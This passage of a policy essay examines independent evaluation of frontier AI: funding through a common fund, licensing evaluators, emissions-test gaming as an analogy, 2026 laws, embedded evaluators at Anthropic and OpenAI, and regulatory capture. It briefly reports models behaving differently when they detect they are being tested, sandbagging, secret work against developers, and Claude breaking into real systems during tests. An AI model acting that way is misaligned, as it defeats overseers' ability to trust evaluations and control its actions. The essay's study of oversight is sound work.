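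Brundage and colleagues go further in trying to remove this pressure. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with developers, and they want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also propose standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

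Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to introduce, and it would provide information that *Audit Cards* found missing from every outside evaluator's report it examined. But readers would still have to judge how far a payment affected the findings. Standard terms are a stronger measure because they prevent a developer from offering an evaluator better access or a longer deadline in exchange for a narrower test. Under either measure, the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

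Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of the report's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in creating demand for audits. But they also know the present arrangements unusually well.

### Paying through a common fund

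Kalkar and colleagues propose an alternative way to fund independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. A law would require developers to pay into a common fund in advance. Their fees would depend on the expected work, including the number of model families they have and the complexity of the assessments. An administrator would collect the money and pay the IVOs, and neither developers nor IVOs would have a role in governing the fund.

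An evaluation would go through these steps:

1. IVOs bid for the work by submitting a plan for the evaluation.
2. A committee rejects bids that lack the necessary skills, staff or security, and compares the costs of the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it uses rotation or a competitive process to choose one.
3. The developer can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
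4. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages, such as collecting the data and submitting the final report. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
5. The body that licenses IVOs reviews some evaluations, choosing them partly at random and partly because the stakes are high or someone has complained. Serious or repeated faults stop an IVO from getting new work.

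The administrator can pay an IVO without seeing its findings, so it has less opportunity to reward particular results. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original IVO could block.

The design follows the Gujarat experiment in taking both the choice and the payment away from the company under review. It differs in several details:

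| | Gujarat experiment | Kalkar and colleagues' fund |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Random | Committee, after bids |
| Price | Flat fee, set in advance | Depends on the bid |
| Repeat tests | Random 20% of readings | After specific warning signs |
| Reward for good work | Higher pay for accuracy | Better chance of future work |

Bidding could bring back some of the price pressure that undermined audits in Gujarat. The committee would reject technically inadequate plans, but an IVO could still promise a thorough evaluation and then save money by doing it carelessly. Fixed fees would reduce that temptation, but they are harder to set for AI because evaluations vary much more than pollution audits do.

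Repeat tests are the other important difference. If an IVO expects them only after a warning sign, it can try to avoid raising suspicion, but it can't avoid being selected at random. The licensing body's reviews are partly random, but examining an IVO's records reveals less than rerunning its tests. For automated tests, repeating a random sample would add little to the plan's cost.

Assignment also works better with a reasonable number of qualified evaluators. Pollution auditors use standard methods, so one could easily replace another. If only two organisations can test a model for a specialised danger, the developer will know it will probably get the same evaluators again, and may offer them other work or a future job. Kalkar and colleagues propose using part of the fund for training and shared methods, which could gradually increase the number of evaluators.

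Parts of the scheme already exist in other industries. American public companies must pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. But the companies still hire those auditors themselves, so this is a precedent for compulsory funding but not for independent assignment. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require an outside review of a financial firm. Either the firm or the authority appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays even when the authority chooses.

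Research on air pollution offers another model. The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which keeps its scientific committees independent of both.

Voluntary funds are easier to start but less secure. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss a member who rules against it. But the board relies on Meta to add money from time to time. A developer that dislikes its evaluators' findings could likewise let a voluntary fund run out of money.

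Kalkar and colleagues therefore want compulsory payments, with legal action against developers that don't pay. They acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan, including the fund's administrator and the bodies that would certify individual evaluators, either don't exist yet or have no authority to do this work.

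## Evaluation required by law

A law can compel developers to provide evidence and money. It can also punish false reports and decide who may work as an evaluator. But when a test determines whether a company may sell its product, the company has a strong reason to game it. Carmakers, for example, have gamed emissions tests extensively.

### What a law can compel

Under a voluntary agreement, an evaluator that asks for too much may lose its access. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a law could settle disputes over access. Before testing, the evaluator records its question, the version of the system it will test and the evidence it needs. A developer that objects to a request must propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms.

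A developer might still withhold evidence, so Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. Suppose a developer has to meet ten safety requirements and knows it would fail three. If the evaluator leaves out whatever it can't assess, the developer can withhold the evidence on those three and get a report of seven passes out of seven. Requiring the evaluator to list the gaps would show readers that three requirements remain unresolved.

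The power to demand evidence must also extend to whoever holds that evidence. When Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system, the agency depended on an outside contractor and failed to provide complete data on time. A bank that buys an AI model would depend on the model's developer in much the same way. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to share information with the evaluators of their customers' systems.

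Penalties are harder to set. A fine deters a false report only if its size multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds the developer's gain. If a false report is worth $100 million in extra sales and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine must exceed $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act covers developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

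A regulator's power to stop a company from selling its product is a stronger threat than most fines. American regulators used it to make Volkswagen tell the truth.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's cheating software in diesel cars recognised the official laboratory test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls properly during the test but weakened them on the road, where nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit.

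In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the study hoping to show that diesels could be clean. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in a Californian government laboratory.

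The researchers could show that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical problems and updated the software, but California regulators tested the cars again and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

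The compulsory test missed the software for about six years because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would involve. Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring something else, and the regulator then used its power over sales to get an explanation. AI evaluation could divide the work similarly, but only for models already on sale. Anyone can rent a car or pay to use a released model, but outsiders need the developer's consent or a legal order to test a model that the developer uses only internally.

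AI models can behave differently depending on who is testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, changed the identity shown to a model but kept the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they appeared to be talking to an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

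Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, which would be the closest equivalent of a road test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Evaluators probably need both random samples and targeted tests, since a dangerous ability that few people ask for would rarely appear in a random sample.

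### Official and real emissions in Europe

Volkswagen broke the law, but European carmakers also gamed their official carbon dioxide test legally. The official figure affected car taxes in many countries, and carmakers had to pay penalties if the average emissions of their new cars exceeded a target. Loose rules let carmakers prepare the test car in ways that no ordinary driver would, for example by reducing its rolling resistance. The test lasted 20 minutes, at an average speed of about 34 km/h, and the car stood still for about a quarter of that time. Some new technology, such as systems that switch off the engine when a car stops, therefore helped more in the test than on the road.

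The ICCT compared official figures with the fuel consumption that drivers and company fleets recorded. It estimated that real emissions from new cars were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2015. Over the same period, average official emissions fell by 29%, from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre. With the gap added back, emissions fell by only about 8%, from about 185 to 170 grams. Roughly 70% of the official improvement therefore did not occur on the road.

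Europe began to introduce a longer, faster and stricter test in September 2017. A later ICCT study used German drivers' records to measure the gap under the new test, leaving out plug-in hybrids:

| Official test | Year | Real emissions above official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 2001 | about 9% |
| Old | 2015 | 42% |
| New | 2018 | about 8% |
| New | 2022 | about 14% |

The new test removed most of the gap, but the gap then widened again by about 1.6 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 2.4 under the old test.

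Carmakers' behaviour during the changeover may explain part of that growth. The European Commission found in 2018 that some carmakers were declaring higher emissions under the new test than their own measurements justified. Future targets would be percentage cuts from a baseline that depended on the new test, so a higher starting figure would make those targets easier to meet. The same incentive could lead an AI developer to sandbag. The inflated figures would have made the gap look unusually small at first, and the gap would have grown as carmakers stopped inflating them.

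The Commission now also collects data from fuel meters inside new cars. Among cars from 2021, petrol models emitted about 24% more than their official figures and diesels 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much, mainly because people drove on electricity less often than the official formula assumed. Regulators can use this data to see where an official figure has stopped being useful, although the meters don't prevent gaming. For AI, the equivalent would be data on failures and incidents after release, which Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to use.

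### The rules for AI in December 2026

Several laws and agreements now mention outside evaluation of AI, but few require it, and even fewer stop developers from choosing their own evaluator.

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Who decides on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Expected for the most capable general-purpose models, with exceptions | Usually the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No public body assigns the auditor |
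| California SB 813 | Not required | The state approves IVOs that apply |
| New York RAISE Act | No yearly audit | Not applicable |
| White House accord | External auditor by 31 December 2026, not legally binding | The developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Assessment every six months | Department of Commerce licenses IVOs |

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which also commits them to using independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it has searched and found no qualified evaluator. The code does not settle how much access is appropriate for evaluators, and it requires developers to publish summaries only where these help to manage the risk.

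Unlike the other rules in the table, the AI Act also lets a public authority, the European Commission's AI Office, evaluate a model directly, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. Since August 2026 the office has been able to fine developers that refuse.

A different procedure applies to high-risk uses such as face recognition. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that some of these systems need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state. The notified body examines technical documents and can run tests. But a company can normally choose among notified bodies, which encourages it to look for a lenient one. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into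 Force* (2026).

Illinois has the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits cover catastrophic risks, and auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. If "financially independent" only bars auditors from owning shares in a developer, they will still have a reason to please it, because they will want to be hired again the next year.

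New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public can therefore read how a developer says it manages risk, but gets no independent assessment of whether that account is true.

According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the White House accord covers more of the leading companies but has no legal weight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent board committee at each company review that company's compliance by 31 January 2027. Each company negotiates access and publication with its own auditor.

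Congress could replace these private bargains with a common rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, compares the three main federal proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that would oversee evaluations and could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, the same kind of power regulators used against Volkswagen. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer choose their evaluators.

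Even a voluntary check can become a target if passing it is valuable enough. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five IVOs, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in its favour in civil cases. A company facing lawsuits would want the certificate whether or not its system was safe, just as carmakers wanted low official emissions figures.

### Licensing the evaluators

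California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, is the first American law to set up a state framework for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs). To be approved, an organisation must apply to the state's Government Operations Agency and demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Nobody has to hire an approved IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

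A licence is useful mainly because the state can revoke it, which gives an evaluator something to lose besides its next contract. But the state first needs a way to recognise bad work. Until there are bodies to certify evaluators, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an agency start with what it can already check, such as staff expertise and record-keeping, and add proven test methods to the requirements as researchers develop them. A licence would cover only certain kinds of work, so an IVO licensed to assess AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't automatically be allowed to assess hacking abilities.

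They also propose hiding practice cases among an evaluator's ordinary work, an idea from forensic laboratories. For example, an overseer could send an IVO a model with a known flaw and see whether the IVO finds it. Over five such tests, a careless IVO that misses half of the flaws would have a 97% chance of missing at least one, but an IVO that finds 90% of them would still have a 41% chance. The overseer would therefore have to judge an IVO on its whole record instead of withdrawing its licence after a single failure.

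The state also has to decide what an evaluator tests. A bill in Ohio would let each IVO choose which risks to assess, so an IVO could attract customers by choosing easy ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need checking. They also propose limiting every finding to the version and use that the IVO tested, so that a developer couldn't advertise one model with another's result, as Meta did with Llama 4.

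The proposed compromise on secrecy would give the licensing body and the company the full report, including confidential evidence. The public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. Outsiders couldn't check the evidence, but at least one body besides the developer and its evaluator could.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For now, the closest outside scrutiny of unreleased models depends on the developers' consent. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies and promised them freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to report their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

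In the negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports but defended its practice of redacting confidential information.

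Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material.

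Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs permission to publish. The middle level provides more information and lets the evaluator publish without approval, subject to redactions. The highest, which METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access after its first review. This creates a risk of evaluator capture, because a newcomer that wants more access has a reason to please the company that grants it.

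Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes independence among the qualities an evaluator needs and gives holding shares in the developer as an example of a conflict. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and has run a joint business group with Accenture since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Unlike Faculty, the nonprofits in discussions with Anthropic would use their own money.

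OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against the company.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
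- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but objects that they get much less than employee-level access. Their projects are short, they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed make a similar complaint. They have a dispute with the company, but the agreed terms support much of what they say. Transluce, for example, can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

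Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken claims, but it could keep an employee's warning out of the published report if no document supports it.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who work inside a company and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

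### What METR reported and what Anthropic withheld

METR's recent published reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can learn under voluntary terms. The embedded team has just begun its work and produced none of these reviews.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of AI that automates AI research. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version. An outside review can therefore improve a developer's report even when the reviewer has no legal power.

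METR next examined the section of Anthropic's August report that covers misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on 20 October that the risk of catastrophe had probably been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

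The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

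A second investigation, in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much greater access this time, but the redactions were also much heavier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

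METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

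That is a serious argument, and it would still apply if the law required evaluation. But Anthropic decided for itself how much to disclose. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposed system, the licensing body would see the full evidence and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

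### Cost, speed and scarce experts

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. American drug companies have paid fees towards government reviews of their products since 1992, so developers of a risky product, rather than taxpayers, can bear the expense. Small companies could struggle to pay, but a law can exempt them or charge them less. Kalkar and colleagues would also require an IVO only where a system's use justifies it. The same model might need a check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

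The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. METR's October review covered models from July, and ETV Bharat reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. If a developer releases a model every two months and an audit takes three, the auditor's report will be at least one model behind. A yearly audit, as in Illinois, can still check whether a company tests its models properly and acts on the results, since those procedures change less often than the models. But customers can't learn from it whether the newest model is safe. Evaluators need continuous access to judge that, which is the best argument for having them work inside the company.

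Continuous access requires more experts, and there are few of them. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the existing evaluators come from much the same social and professional circles as the developers' staff, and may share their blind spots. One secrecy measure that Reuters describes would worsen the shortage by preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Money for training can enlarge the pool, but not before the deadline at the end of December.

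Training also can't teach methods that nobody has invented. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that financial auditors check accounts against settled standards, whereas AI researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She argues that it is too early to ask auditors to certify that a model won't, and that developers should publish their evidence so that many researchers can examine it and work out what the standards should be. Her argument is strongest for the newest dangers. Auditors can already check simpler claims, such as whether a developer tested the model it released or reported every serious incident.

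Governments face the same shortage. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no documented case of it running a model. A country in that position could pass a law requiring independent evaluation and still depend on foreign institutes or the developers to carry it out.

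## How regulators are captured, and what prevents it

A government that can't test AI models itself has to rely on what developers and evaluators tell it. Economists have studied this kind of dependence in older industries, and their theories explain how a regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees, sometimes without any corruption.

### Concentrated interests and hidden evidence

The classic theory of regulatory capture, by the economist George Stigler (1971), treats regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can subsidise an industry, keep out its competitors or fix its prices, and the industry can offer campaign money and future jobs in return.

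Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and gives the money to five companies. Each company gains $20 million and has good reason to hire lobbyists, but few customers will spend an afternoon opposing a rule that costs them a dollar. Stigler took the idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones from Mancur Olson, another economist (ProMarket, 2021).

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His conclusion was too sweeping, which is also the first criticism in an otherwise appreciative ProMarket essay.

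Even rules that protect the public can favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs so much that established companies can manage it far more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market.

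Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained in 1991 how an agency can favour a firm without the legislature noticing. In their model, a legislature asks an agency to find out what it costs a firm to provide a service. If the agency reports proof that the costs are low, the legislature can pay the firm less, so the firm wants the agency to hide any proof it finds. The agency can't forge evidence, but it can claim to have found nothing, and the legislature can't tell whether that is true.

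The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for producing evidence, or by reducing what the firm would gain from hiding it. In the model, an interest group also has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed, as an AI developer with a bad safety result does.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve bribery. An official may simply hope for a job in the industry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), also describe information capture, in which companies shape what officials know by withholding facts, choosing which examples to share or sending more material than anyone can assess. In cultural capture, officials favour the views of people they admire, know socially or see as members of their own group.

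### The price of silence

A simple model shows how many evaluators it might take to stop a developer from hiding a bad result. The figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose that hiding the result is worth G = $10 million to the developer. An evaluator that stays silent loses r = $1 million, for example because it gives up a reward for reporting. The developer can compensate the evaluator, but a bribe keeps only half its value because both sides have to disguise it. The developer must therefore pay $2 million to make up for a loss of $1 million. For n evaluators:

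cost of silence = n × r / 0.5

Paying five evaluators to hide the result would cost the developer $10 million, which is all it would gain. With more than five, the developer would lose money, provided that the evaluators all hold the same evidence and act independently.

| Who holds the evidence | Cost of silence | Developer's profit from hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent evaluators | $10 million | $0 |
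| Six independent evaluators | $12 million | −$2 million |
| Six evaluators with a common funder that can silence them | $2 million | $8 million |
| Six evaluators that the developer picked | $2.4 million | $7.6 million |
| Only two of six independent evaluators | $4 million | $6 million |

In the third row, the developer pays only the funder, which also loses $1 million by keeping the result quiet. In the fourth, the developer picks evaluators that depend on its contracts and lose only $0.2 million each by staying silent. Six evaluators may therefore give no more protection than one.

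The last row is a problem even when everyone is honest, because evaluators often find different things. If each has an independent 50% chance of finding the bad result, six evaluators will all find it only once in 64 times. A 95% chance that at least six find it would require 18 evaluators.

Fewer evaluators are needed if silence costs each of them more, or if the developer gains less from hiding the result. Two would be enough if silence cost each evaluator $3 million, perhaps because it could lose its licence, or if the developer gained only $3 million. A regulator could reduce that gain by basing its decision on several kinds of evidence, so that less depends on any one test.

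The model assumes that the developer has to buy the evaluator's silence. But an evaluator that sincerely agrees that a worrying result is unimportant will keep quiet even if it is offered nothing.

### What counts as proof

A rule that suits an industry may also suit the public. If, after heavy lobbying, a regulator switches from yearly audits to audits every two years, it may have given in to pressure, or it may have learned that the yearly audits found nothing new.

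Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A convincing case of capture needs an account of the public interest that others can challenge, and evidence that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. It also needs evidence that the industry intended this change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. In the audit example, critics would have to show that the yearly audits were worth having and that lobbying, rather than the audit results, changed the regulator's mind.

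Carpenter and Moss distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, and weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still better than nothing, so abolishing the rules would be the wrong response to weak capture. They also describe corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules or their enforcement. This is the opposite of the strategy usually associated with Stigler, in which companies use strict rules to keep out competitors.

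### Interviews, lobbying and news reports

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. Most of them feared that capture might lead to weak rules or none at all.

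Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, lobbying or other direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control over information in 9. A former congressional staffer compared technical debates with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily.

These interviews used a small, non-random sample, and no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force. Wei and colleagues warn against treating the findings as a forecast.

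Lobbying records show that industry has had more access to AI policymakers than other groups. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Senior European Commission members held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry. These figures show who had the opportunity to influence policy, but not whether policy changed as a result.

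Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 capture mechanisms and found 249 instances. That total is hard to interpret because 25 of the articles came from an expert-compiled collection about regulation and industry influence. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search.

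The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussing their differences, the two people labelling each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some categories, such as exaggerating what AI can do, describe behaviour that may never affect a regulation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

The study's specific cases are more useful. The study found ten instances of the revolving door, in which people move between government and the industry. In four of them, officials held a stake in a company while in office.

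### European standards and the code of practice

In the European Union, companies help write the rules that apply the AI Act in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the technical standards for high-risk systems come from a committee whose members are largely from industry. The accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but doesn't set a minimum, so a company can follow it and still decide how accurate its system needs to be.

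Independent experts chaired the nine-month drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, and more than 1,000 participants took part. But the Act gives developers a leading role, with everyone else in support. Towards the end, critics complained that several American developers had privileged access to the drafting. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2025 article for this, but it is not independent confirmation because one of those colleagues, Oueslati, co-wrote it.

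Birhane and colleagues add that the code became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. If both accounts are right, policy moved the way many developers wanted, and some of them had an unusual opportunity to push it there. But there is no evidence that their access caused the change, and governments also wanted lighter rules. The code also did not please the whole industry. Its 24 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

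### Public comments and claims about immature science

American agencies generally must invite public comments before adopting a rule. If companies were using comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, their comments should contain more evidence than anyone else's.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) finds little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators. The study analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

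However, citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Trade associations, which typically represent the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Companies may also put less evidence into public comments because they can reach officials in other ways.

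Companies can use research on AI evaluation to influence regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies describe the science of evaluation as rigorous when they defend voluntary commitments and as immature when they oppose binding rules. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

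The two descriptions are compatible if a test is good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too crude to determine a legal penalty. A claim can therefore be true and also serve a company's interests. Regulators need their own experts to work out which rules the evidence can already support.

### Do safety rules shut out smaller companies?

Critics often accuse the largest developers of supporting safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. If an audit costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that technology-specific laws tend to entrench established companies, which are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

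The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study described a subtler strategy. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it has little to change while its competitors have to spend money to catch up.

Only three of the 17 interviews discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it mattered. One argued that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, but that is no longer a good reason for doubt. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. That argument applies better to rivals at the frontier than to small companies that adapt existing models.

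The industry's behaviour doesn't fit the accusation well either. SB 1047 would have imposed documentation and review requirements on only the largest AI companies, yet large parts of the industry fought it, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Yew and Judge report that Google also asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and that the final law partially does so. These cases look more like corrosive capture than an attempt to build barriers.

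Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them, as New York did. Dickinson would prefer to rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which apply to everyone and give no single industry its own rules to influence. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and until then the developer would keep control of the evidence.

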